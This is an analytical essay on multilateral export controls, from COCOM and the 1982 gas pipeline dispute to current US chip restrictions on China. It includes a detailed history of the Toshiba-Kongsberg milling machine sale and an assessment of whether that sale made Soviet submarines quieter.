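If B withholds, A gains $20 million by selling and nothing by withholding. If B sells, A loses $30 million by selling and $80 million by withholding. A therefore does better by selling in either case, and so does B. Both sell and each loses $30 million, although both would have been better off if both had withheld. The firms have even less reason to hold back than their governments, since they collect the profit and bear almost none of the harm.

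A penalty for selling can change this. If it costs B more than $20 million, B will withhold as long as A does. The penalty must exceed $50 million for B to withhold even when A is selling.

Repeated orders can also help, if A quickly finds out that B is selling. Suppose B sells secretly and A starts selling as soon as it notices. B gains $20 million in each year of secret sales and loses $30 million in each year after that. If A notices after one year, B has a net loss of $10 million by the end of the second. If A takes five years, B has gained $100 million, and it would take more than three years of losses to cancel that gain.

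COCOM's weekly meetings meant that members quickly learned of sales made openly. The committee was worse at tracking the smaller sales, worth about $100 million a year in total, that members could make without asking first. Governments filed their reports on these sales an average of 18 months late, and some didn't file any. French and German officials trusted business rivalry more, because firms closely watched competitors who might be breaking the rules.

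In the early years the United States could also penalize countries by ending their aid. It gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. In 1957 one member, acting on its own, dropped the extra restrictions that COCOM had placed on China during the Korean War. The others felt they had to follow.

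COCOM survived for another 37 years without this financial leverage, so the members must have had other reasons to stay. They all accepted that they should withhold weapons technology from the Soviet bloc. The lists also gave some members a convenient excuse for refusing sales. If China pressed Japan to sell it something with military uses, for example, Japan could refuse and blame COCOM.

### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

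The limits of that shared purpose became obvious when the Reagan administration tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the administration restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, but European firms could still supply the project, partly with turbines based on American technology.

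In June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to these firms. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, which collects oral histories of US diplomacy, remembered "a huge and bloody internal administration debate" before the decision. The new rules applied to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent foreign companies that used American technical data under licence, including data they had bought before the rules existed.

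In a formal protest that August, the European Community (1982) argued that international law generally lets a state regulate people on its territory and its own nationals abroad. A French company making turbines in France under an American licence was neither on American territory nor an American national. The Community added that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also pointed out that Washington had used its legal powers for foreign policy controls, and so had not claimed that national security was at stake.

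Britain went further and ordered four companies to ignore the American embargo. Hansard (1982) records the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, telling the House of Lords that the embargo interfered with existing contracts and put many jobs at risk. One of the companies was in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20%. Lord Cockfield also complained that the United States was still shipping large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union while asking its allies to bear the cost of sanctions. The companies had to choose between breaking British law and risking their access to American goods.

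Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982. They had barely affected the Soviet Union, but Wallerstein and Snyder found lasting damage among the allies. Britain and France used laws that barred local firms from complying with foreign embargoes. No other member agreed afterwards to require re-export licences or make intrusive checks on buyers, and several began to suspect that American security arguments were a cover for other aims.

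COCOM itself kept working. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, senior officials met with a full agenda in 1983, during the dispute, and approved a revised list and a system of continuous reviews in 1985. The allies refused to join a campaign against Soviet gas exports, but they still withheld goods they agreed were militarily important. The dispute is therefore better evidence about adding new aims to a control than about pursuing its original aim.

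### Supercomputers and the agreement with Japan

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. COCOM already covered the communist states, so the agreement mainly concerned other countries that might use the machines to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The United States and Japan were the only two serious suppliers, so no third country could easily take the sales they gave up.

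The United States caused the trouble. It had agreed with Japan on a threshold of 195 MTOPS in June 1991, according to a White House statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). In September 1993 the Clinton administration decided to raise the threshold to 2,000. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that computer firms praised the decision. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that Japan protested against the unilateral decision and would go only to 1,500.

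Two years later Washington wanted much higher limits. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (Yomiuri Shimbun, 1995), an opinion article opposing the change, describes a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted looser limits. American firms complained that Japan was stalling to protect its own manufacturers from stronger American competitors. The governments had reached an accommodation by December, but *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reported that American officials wouldn't say whether Japan had changed its rules.

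Both explanations of Japan's reluctance are plausible. Japan had more reason than the United States to worry about Chinese missiles. It would also have gained less from a higher limit if, as the article says, Japanese machines competed only with the slowest American models. When two suppliers loosen their controls together, the one with the better product gets most of the new orders. Having few suppliers made the agreement possible, but the stronger supplier still wanted to sell.

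### The case that controls on China will weaken

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in September 2025 by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, predicts that the controls on China will weaken as COCOM's did, and probably faster. They argue that control lists grow because a country's civilian industry supports its armed forces, so officials can nearly always find a military reason to add another product. Officials add more in response to foreign policy crises, and politicians gain by accusing their opponents of leaving gaps. A former Biden administration official told them that keeping the controls on China narrow was a daily battle against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies.

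COCOM's own list only partly fits this pattern. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased. In March 1976 it had 149. Item counts can mislead, though, because one entry for manufacturing know-how can cover a great deal of civilian trade. The Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to such know-how in the late 1970s.

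Some of the additions to the US chip rules since 2022 closed gaps in the original control. When BIS covered the A800 in 2023, for example, it was pursuing the same aim as in 2022. Restricting a Chinese firm over human rights or a spy balloon adds a new aim, which partners may not share. The pipeline dispute suggests that adding new aims endangers a coalition more than closing gaps does.

Lind and Mastanduno's next premise is that enforcement weakens as the list of controlled goods grows and the target learns to evade the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within about a decade.

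This is good evidence that the target learned, but not that longer lists weakened enforcement. COCOM's list was fairly stable in the 1970s, when enforcement worsened. Détente and an arms race that relied more on technology seem better explanations. A remaining lead of four to six years is also significant, although nobody can say how much of it was due to COCOM.

They then argue that partners have less reason to cooperate against China than they had against the Soviet Union. Soviet forces directly threatened most COCOM members, while the Netherlands and Germany face no comparable threat from China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of COCOM members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

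This seems to be the strongest part of the argument. Suppose B in the earlier example estimates the harm from the rival's machines at $40 million instead of $80 million. It then gains $60 million if it sells alone and $10 million if A sells too. A can no longer deter B by threatening to sell as well, because B prefers both selling to both withholding. B will withhold while A does only if the penalty for selling is more than $60 million.

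The last premise is that China is a harder target than the Soviet Union, which obtained a lot of Western technology but struggled to reproduce and improve it. Chinese firms have been good at both and already make advanced chips. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the controls work best early on and may even speed up China's progress over the long run.

### Replies to the argument

Lind and Mastanduno themselves concede the most important objection, that the United States and its close allies dominate the technology. COCOM's industrial list ran from machine tools and computers to petroleum products and rubber. By the mid-1950s, fifteen governments had to apply it, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland also made some of the goods. The controls on advanced chipmaking depend on far fewer firms. If the Netherlands refuses to license ASML's most advanced lithography machines for China, no Japanese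 or German company can supply them instead.

A sole supplier can't lose the order to a rival, but it gives up the whole order instead of half, which in the example means $100 million rather than $50 million. A control that depends on one Dutch company is easier to coordinate than most of COCOM's controls were, but it puts a large share of the cost on one country.

Another reply is that COCOM outlived the Battle Act's threats, détente and the pipeline dispute. *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin, 1990) recounts that some West German politicians proposed abolishing it in 1989. In June 1990, with communist governments falling across Eastern Europe, the members agreed to remove many restrictions. The committee had survived four decades of quarrels, and it ended because the bloc it targeted disappeared. This suggests that partners can tolerate friction,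 but it also supports Lind and Mastanduno's view that shared fear did much to keep them committed.

Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits COCOM with a critical role in the West's Cold War victory and wants the United States to organise a successor with effective enforcement. His main evidence that COCOM worked is how backward Russia looked to visitors after 1989, but Soviet economic planning could equally explain that. He acknowledges that China's place in world trade makes the task much harder and that American controls alone won't be enough. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal new body because it would make governments choose sides openly, and they think some, such as South Korea, might decline to join.

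The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor substitute because one member can sell an item that another has just refused to sell. In 1998, 31 of its 33 members supported a proposal to drop controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, with only the United States and Britain objecting.

### The coalition on chipmaking equipment

Washington has instead negotiated with each government separately. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some exports of chipmaking equipment, which affects ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress".

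The resulting rules differ between countries. The United States publishes a list of Chinese companies that need licences. Japan avoids naming China in its rules, and European governments are reluctant to target a single country. South Korean firms cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but in 2025 South Korea had no equivalent law. Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals, a major Japanese export. The United States gave TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China with restricted technology below the most advanced level.

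COCOM's decisions applied to all members at once, but when governments negotiate controls separately, some act before others. The United States announced its restrictions before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile chemicals and lithography machines. They couldn't get ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so they bought the older deep-ultraviolet type in bulk. Chinese chipmakers have since used those machines to make more advanced chips than many observers expected.

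The suppliers keep some influence after a sale because lithography machines need servicing and software updates. The second Trump administration asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the work that ASML and Tokyo Electron staff do at Chinese plants. ASML had already promised such support in its sales contracts, so a Dutch ban would make the company break them. Lord Cockfield raised the same objection about existing contracts in 1982.

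### American rules for foreign products

To close these gaps, the United States relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, because it can cover a machine that contains no American parts. A separate "de minimis" test is based on the share of American content in a foreign product. In October 2023 BIS set the threshold for that share at zero for some advanced lithography equipment bound for China.

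BIS expanded its reach again in December 2024. Almost every modern factory contains at least one American chip, and the research firm Rhodium Group, which Lind and Mastanduno cite, described the new standard as covering certain foreign-made tools if the plant that made them, or a major component of it, contained even one.

The legal claim resembles the one that European governments rejected in 1982, but chipmakers now depend more heavily on American suppliers. Emily Kilcrease, an export control specialist whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that virtually no chip in the world can be made without American tools or design software. A company that defied Washington could lose the tools and software it needs to stay in business, and its government couldn't replace them by passing a law.

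But firms can reduce the penalty by removing American technology from their products. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, after the United States tightened its satellite rules. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the think tank CEPA, writes that Europe subsidised its own component makers and that foreign firms advertised satellites as free of American controls. Chipmaking tools are probably harder to redesign than satellites, but America's partners will gain more from escaping the rule the longer the United States relies on it.

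### Chinese retaliation

China can penalise governments that withhold technology from it, which the Soviet Union could rarely do. China supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, gallium and germanium, and has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals to the United States in response to American controls. It warned South Korea against exporting products containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. It has also sanctioned companies and withheld approval for mergers.

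Suppose China's retaliation would cost B $30 million a year for withholding. If B still estimates the harm at $40 million, the American penalty for selling must exceed $90 million, rather than $60 million, to deter a sale. The United States and China are then both threatening the ally, and its decision may have little to do with how dangerous it thinks the exports are.

Retaliation can also hurt China by giving its customers a reason to develop other mines and refineries. But new mines take time to open, and China's mineral restrictions appear to have influenced the US government in 2025.

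### The H20 and H200 decisions

In August 2025, the Trump administration reopened the H20 sales to China that it had restricted on security grounds. At the same time, it lifted restrictions on American chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such trades compromise the aim of reducing the rival's military capabilities.

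The administration went further in January 2026 with a rule permitting sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. Each sale still needs a licence and a willing Chinese buyer, so the rule alone is a poor guide to how many chips China will receive.

Supporters of such sales argue that they pay for the next generation of American chips and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Past controls did hurt the American economy. Wallerstein and Snyder cite an estimate that they cost it about $9.3 billion in 1985, including lost sales to allies. American firms exported about $62 billion of manufactured goods under licence that year. Lewis notes that when the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and became a competitor. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but thinks this benefit rarely makes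 up for the damage to American industry.

The revenue argument depends on whether factories have spare capacity. If they don't, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China will probably go to another customer, and Nvidia loses little. If they do, the sale brings in extra money for research, but it also gives China a chip it would not otherwise have had.

The dependence argument has a different weakness, because a supplier gains influence from a customer's dependence only if it might stop selling, and each interruption gives the customer another reason to find a replacement. Beijing had long wanted self-sufficiency in chips. Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it within a few months, which reminded Chinese firms that they could lose their supply and gave them more chips to use until they had replacements. Selling steadily might create more dependence, but it would mean giving up most of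 the control.

Bargaining over controls also encourages the other side to create something to trade. If Beijing can win back access to chips by restricting minerals, it has good reason to restrict minerals again. Opponents of the sales worry more that the chips would directly add to China's computing power, the area where the United States has its clearest advantage.

Allies have their own complaint, much like Lord Cockfield's about grain. The Netherlands gives up sales of lithography machines partly to keep China from making advanced AI chips. If Nvidia can then sell advanced chips to China, ASML loses revenue while an American company gains it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, warned that Washington's changes of course were making it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It also argued that chips were becoming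 a weaker point of control anyway, because of smuggling and more efficient algorithms.

Pressure within the United States has pushed both to tighten export controls and to ease them. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop, and members of Congress publicised Western products that seemed to have helped the Soviet army. But in June 1990, as IBM and other large companies pressed for new markets in Eastern Europe, the House of Representatives voted 312 to 86 to ease the controls.

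In 2026 Congress was again trying to tighten controls the president had loosened. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April. The Chip Security Act, which was also moving through Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

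## Machine tools and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for cutting ship propellers. COCOM's rules clearly forbade the sale, yet both companies had export licences from their own governments. American officials later blamed the equipment for making Soviet submarines quieter and estimated the cost at tens of billions of dollars. The controls failed because governments did not adequately check whether exporters followed the rules they had agreed on.

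### Numerical control and the number of axes

A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter. Under numerical control, the cutter follows coded instructions instead of being moved by an operator. Early controllers had fixed electronic circuits and read their instructions from punched tape. In the 1970s manufacturers began building programmable computers into controllers, which made it much easier to switch a machine from one complicated part to another.

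An axis is a direction in which the machine can move the cutter or the workpiece, either along a line or by turning. The more axes the machine can move at once, the more complicated the shapes it can cut. With two, the cutter can trace a curve on a plane, such as the rim of a wheel. With three, it can follow a curved surface, but it always points the same way. With five, usually three straight and two turning, it can also tilt to stay at the right angle to the surface.

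A propeller blade twists, so its slope changes from hub to tip, and the neighbouring blades get in the cutter's way. A cutter that can't tilt leaves ridges that workers have to grind off by hand, and it may not reach some of the surface.

By the early 1980s, COCOM members could freely sell the Soviet bloc only controllers that coordinated two axes at once and had no programmable computer. They could license three-axis controllers case by case, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. A five-axis controller was well over the limit.

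### The Bryant ball-bearing grinders

American officials had argued for years about an earlier machine tool sale. In 1972 the Commerce Department licensed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to sell the Soviet Union precision grinders for making miniature ball bearings. Such bearings go into the gyroscopes that missiles use to sense direction, and a rough or uneven bearing makes a missile less accurate.

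Critics said the grinders had let the Soviet Union mass-produce accurate guidance systems and so threaten American missile silos. Defenders replied that Soviet industry could already make good enough bearings and that other countries sold comparable grinders. A missile also needs few bearings, so a factory with mediocre machines can make a large batch, measure them all and keep the best. This is wasteful but may be acceptable for a weapon.

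Settling the dispute would have required tracing the grinders to particular factories and the bearings to particular missiles. The Commerce Department had licensed equipment for several locations in the Soviet Union. When GAO reviewed the case about ten years later for *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries*, some of the people who knew about such cases were unavailable and others remembered them poorly. The claim that the grinders improved Soviet missiles is plausible but unproven.

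Bryant told the government what it was selling, so officials knew what they were approving and could argue afterwards about whether they had been right. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, officials approved the machines described in the paperwork, which were not the machines being sold.

### The sale to the Baltic shipyard

According to Wicken, in autumn 1979 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of numerically controlled milling machines. Wako approached Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Because Japanese export officials were already watching Wako over its trade with Vietnam, C. Itoh, a much larger trading house and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, took over the sale.

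Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four of its MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across, moving nine axes at once. The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that had recently supplied a Soviet power-equipment factory. They told both companies that the equipment had to be better than the export rules allowed.

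The parties negotiated five contracts in 1981, which Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes:

- C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport the four machines, with spare parts and service for five years.
- Kongsberg's trading arm sold Tekmashimport a controller and a service agreement.
- Kongsberg's trading arm agreed to supply the controllers that Toshiba Machine would install before shipment.
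- Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm each agreed, in separate contracts, to pay Wako a finder's fee.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model called the TDP 70/110 to an electric power utility in Leningrad. That model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was supplying the basic version of its NC 2000 controller, which coordinated two axes. Both governments issued licences.

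The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Two were in place by December 1983 and the rest followed in 1984. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sent staff to install them, and Kongsberg trained the operators. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis propeller machines, which it described as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates this sale to April 1983 and says all four were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

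The Soviet Union seems to have paid roughly the normal price, although smugglers can usually charge extra for a forbidden item. King's College London puts the four large machines at $17.4 million, or $4.35 million each, and Wrubel gives the model's ordinary value as $4 million to $5 million. The export control may have caused some delay, since the buyers had to find companies willing to lie.

### Why two companies took the risk

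Kongsberg's computer division had rarely made a profit and was under threat of closure when it signed the contract. It sold about 30% of its controllers in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. It specialised in controllers for complicated machines because larger competitors dominated the market for simple ones. But COCOM's rules let it sell only simple ones in the East. Its sales manager for the region, Bernard Green, said the company would have lost the Toshiba order if it had followed the rules.

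Wicken adds that many European engineers saw the rules as a way for the United States to protect its own industry. Norwegian law did not criminalize breaking COCOM's rules, only giving the authorities false information. The salesmen spent more than a hundred days a year travelling in the East and got to know their customers well, which Wicken suggests may have divided their loyalties.

None of this makes Kongsberg an isolated case. Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that the company had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987 and found that 112 had broken the rules. Wicken's breakdown accounts for all but one of the 141:

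| Controllers | Number | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early computerised model, sold 1974–76 | 32 | Rules unclear at the time |
| NC 2000, two axes | 29 | Allowed |
| NC 2000, three axes | 55 | Needed a special licence, which the company didn't request |
| NC 2000, four axes | 7 | Forbidden, though witnesses said they ran three-axis machines |
| Advanced computerised model, sold from 1978 | 3 | Forbidden |
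| NC 2000, five or nine axes | 14 | Forbidden |

The total of 112 therefore exaggerates the damage. The police did not think the company could be blamed for the 32 early controllers, and Norway could probably have licensed the 55 three-axis ones. Wicken counts only the 17 controllers in the last two rows as giving the Soviet Union technology that the rules were meant to deny it. But even the harmless breaches are evidence of weak enforcement, because a licensing system that missed 55 absent applications was unlikely to catch a false one.

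### Why paper licensing missed the sale

Licensing officers in Oslo and Tokyo compared a company's description of its product with the control list, so a false but consistent description would pass. Neither country's customs service was equipped to inspect exports physically, and Wicken says the same was true of the United States. Inspectors would also have needed to know how a nine-axis machine differs from a two-axis one, and part of the difference was in the software.

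Kongsberg's applications didn't state how many axes each controller could coordinate. They referred to a product list that the company had given the trade ministry in 1977, which described the NC 2000 as free of restrictions. When the Americans raised the case in early 1987, ministry officials reviewed the applications that had misled them before the sale and found no sign of a violation.

Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. Norwegian officials also tended to trust a large state-owned company. Most of the illegal exporters they knew of were small firms that sent goods through third countries. Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine openly named the Soviet Union as the destination, so a search for suspicious routes would have found nothing.

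In Japan, MITI had about 40 people working on strategic export controls and relied largely on companies to describe their goods truthfully, according to the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the Japanese system. MITI's legal authority was also weak. After it used COCOM's rules to keep 19 items out of a trade exhibition in China, a Tokyo court ruled in 1969 that it could restrict exports only for economic reasons. MITI kept applying the rules, and exporters seldom objected. Japanese newspapers later reported that a ministry official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on ways around the rules, so understaffing may not have been the only problem.

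COCOM had a procedure for confirming deliveries. The importing country's government could certify that goods had arrived and promise that nobody would re-export them without permission. This helped when a German company bought a machine and might pass it on to Moscow, but it was useless when Moscow was the declared buyer and the description of the machine was false.

An independent test before shipment would probably have caught the Toshiba sale, because an engineer could have watched the machine move more than two axes at once. The January 2026 US rule requires such a test for AI chips going to China. A test helps less when the exporter describes the product honestly but lies about the customer, because only a check on the buyer can reveal that lie.

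### The French five-axis machines

The Baltic shipyard had received advanced equipment for making propellers before the Toshiba Machine equipment arrived. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for five-axis milling machines made by the French company Ratier Forest, later Forest Line. Most of these machines cut ship propellers, turbine blades and model propellers. The customers included the Baltic shipyard and another shipyard in Kiev.

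At a COCOM meeting in 1976, the French government said it hadn't submitted the sale for approval because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. COCOM's rules at the time mentioned numerical control but not computerised numerical control, which may have been the basis of the French position. The meeting made clear that computerised controllers were forbidden. Yet around 1981 Kongsberg agreed to supply ten more five-axis controllers for Forest Line machines bound for the Soviet Union, this time with false papers.

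France had done something similar with metal-forming presses. When the American company Cyril Bath applied in 1976 to sell ten presses to the Soviet Union, the US government first refused because of their value to the Soviet aircraft industry, but reversed its decision after learning that a French company was already selling comparable presses there. COCOM then refused Cyril Bath's request because France had never admitted to its own sales. Wrubel cites this as an example of how the system could penalize companies that asked permission.

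The French sales make it harder to argue that Toshiba Machine gave the Soviet navy something entirely new, though they don't excuse the company for lying to its own government. Its nine-axis machines were more capable than the French ones, but the shipyard had used five-axis propeller machines since the mid-1970s.

### How the sale came to light

There are two main accounts of the discovery. In one, Wako's Moscow representative, Kazuo Kumagai, fell out with his employer, demanded money for his silence and, when nobody paid, wrote to COCOM in December 1985. In the other, American intelligence worked out what had happened from several clues. Both may be true. Either way, Western governments learned of the sale only after the machines had been running for a year or more.

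*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst's personal account in the CIA's internal journal, dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986. It says the United States used the information to protest to Japan, which denied the allegations. In December 1986 Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, went back to the Japanese government with more complete intelligence. The government again rejected the complaint, relying on information from Toshiba.

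American officials then presented their evidence at a COCOM meeting in Paris in January 1987. Over the next two months, Norway began a serious investigation, while Japan issued another denial. Japan opened an investigation only after the story reached American newspapers that spring, and it admitted the violation between May and July. It took Japan about a year to confirm what American intelligence had already told it.

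Some American officials were sceptical too. A senior Defense Department official told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and the company was clean, although the evidence later changed his mind. Another wanted the agency to report only what it could prove in court. That standard would be hard to meet for most illegal exports, because intelligence services often can't reveal how they know something.

The CIA faced this problem again in August 1987, when it found what the analyst calls strong but not conclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had sent significant microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan had been arguing that the parent company didn't know about its subsidiary's illegal sales and so didn't deserve punishment. Japan denied the new allegation, and American officials who opposed sanctions pressed the CIA to revise its assessment. The CIA refused,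 but the account doesn't show whether anyone ever proved or disproved the claim.

### Penalties and reforms

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for a year from 22 May 1987. It barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and sent Wako a written warning. Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine managers. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and the chief executive of Toshiba Corporation. These details are from a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

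King's College London cites an estimate that the one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, more than three times the $28 million it charged for all eight machines. But a company deciding whether to sell doesn't know whether it will be caught. Suppose it expects a profit of $5 million from the sale and a loss of $100 million if the authorities find out. It would expect to gain on average if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 5%. In 1981, licensing officers never saw the goods, so a salesman could easily have believed the chance was that low.

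Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and charged Green with giving false information. It could do little else because its two-year time limit for prosecuting export violations ran out in June 1987. American politicians were furious that the first investigation ended with only one person charged. By October the police had named three suspects.

Both countries then tightened their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It made attempted violations a crime and gave MITI clear authority to restrict exports for international security. The ministry's export control staff grew from 40 to 103 within about a year. Nearly 2,200 Japanese companies set up internal compliance programmes, and MITI had approved almost 700 of them by about 1990. Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecutions,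 prison sentences of up to five years, and spot checks on companies that sold many controlled goods.

Congress, meanwhile, directed its anger at the companies and their countries. Members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and both houses voted for sanctions in the summer of 1987. The Reagan administration objected that mandatory sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate and could provoke retaliation. American companies that depended on Toshiba, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Honeywell, lobbied against a broad import ban. Apple warned that Toshiba was the only source of a printer for its desktop publishing system. Congress nevertheless passed a trade law with sanctions against Toshiba and Kongsberg in August 1988, and Reagan signed it.

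This dispute did less harm to COCOM than the pipeline dispute of 1982, probably because Japan and Norway accepted that their companies had broken a rule that both governments supported. Norway resisted American sanctions but offered to help repair the damage, and Japan began joint research with the US Navy on detecting submarines. Outside pressure led to real reforms, but only after a public scandal.

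### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

During the Cold War, the US Navy found Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them. A submarine's noise comes from its machinery, the water flowing past its hull, and its propeller. Propeller noise can come from bubbles forming and collapsing around the blades, or from the blades cutting through the disturbed water behind the hull. Smoother, more accurately shaped blades reduce some of this noise.

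Some American politicians said the Toshiba machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Senator Jesse Helms said the distance at which NATO could hear a submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years to make up for it. King's College London gives the full range of damage estimates as $1 billion to $100 billion, which is so wide that it suggests nobody has really measured the damage.

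Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Researchers at Norway's military research institute said that many small improvements had halved their noise about every three years. At that rate, the submarines would have become twenty times quieter between 1967 and 1980, before the Soviet Union signed the Toshiba contract. The rate is only a rough public estimate of something both navies kept secret, but it can explain the quieter submarines without a sudden leap in the 1980s.

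The dates of the new submarine classes also fit badly with the claim. Western sources described the Oscar and Typhoon classes, which they dated to 1981 and 1983, as quieter than older boats, but the first two Toshiba machines were not in place until December 1983. The Sierra, Mike and Akula classes appeared in 1984 and 1985, so the machines could have helped with some of their propellers, but Soviet engineers must have designed the boats earlier.

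Propellers may not have been the main source of noise. Norway's chief of defence wrote in 1985 that the quietest diesel submarines were already so hard to hear that navies needed other ways to find them. A diesel boat's machinery is much easier to isolate than a nuclear boat's. Wicken infers that machinery made most of the noise that navies could detect. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare in the US Navy, called the recent Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

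The navy secretary, John Lehman, said that information from John Walker's spy ring was responsible "in no small measure" for Soviet success in making submarines quieter, while the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the milling machines. Over 17 years, the ring led by Walker, a navy warrant officer, gave the Soviet Union a large amount of information about how the United States tracked submarines, including where it had placed its underwater detectors. Soviet captains could also have used this information to avoid the detectors, so a submarine that went unheard was not necessarily quieter.

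Wrubel connects the two explanations. In her account, the Walker ring told Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise, and Moscow then went looking for machines to make better propellers. If so, the spying led Moscow to buy Toshiba Machine's tools, which were part of what it needed to make them. But Soviet scientists had published important research on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, so the Soviets probably already knew what shape they wanted.

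The Soviets could also make quiet propellers without the Toshiba machines. Propeller makers first cast the metal in a mould, then remove the excess and finish the surface. In the 1980s American shipyards still did much of this work by hand. Norwegian experts, who had exchanged information with American ones, thought Soviet workers could make good quiet propellers the same way, but slowly. The Soviet navy had around 300 submarines to equip, so it would have found faster production very useful.

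The best-supported account of the damage seems to be that the machines let the Soviet Union make good propellers faster, so more submarines had them sooner. Some American sources reported that a noisy submarine went into port and came out much quieter. A new propeller could explain that, but so could work on its machinery during the same visit. It also isn't certain which machines made submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, American officials first suspected the nine-axis machines, then concluded that the five-axis ones had made the submarine propellers and that the larger machines were for aircraft carriers.

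The estimates in tens of billions of dollars are too high, mainly because they attribute the whole cost of better detection to one sale. The United States spent or budgeted $15 billion for new detection systems between 1983 and 1987, mostly before it knew about the machines. It would have needed many of those systems regardless of how the Soviet Union made its propellers.

Several of the people making the claims had other reasons to make them. The CIA analyst says many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines and submarine detection. Wicken thinks the Pentagon's export control office publicised the case to defeat a bill that would have lifted controls on about 40% of the goods then covered. These officials had little reason to prefer a low estimate, though the sale was still a serious violation.

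### Machine tools after COCOM

Governments kept controlling machine tool exports after COCOM closed in 1994. The American control list from 2001, copied on cr.yp.to, still includes precision ball bearings and refers exporters of especially quiet bearings to the State Department, which licenses weapons. The online guide *Classification Details* shows that machine tools and numerically controlled equipment remain in the same category.

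The Wassenaar Arrangement's limits are based on how accurately a machine can position its cutter and how many axes it can move at once. Five-axis machines are now common in civilian factories, so the number of axes alone no longer distinguishes unusual machines from ordinary ones. As with supercomputers, officials have kept the control workable by focusing on the most capable machines.

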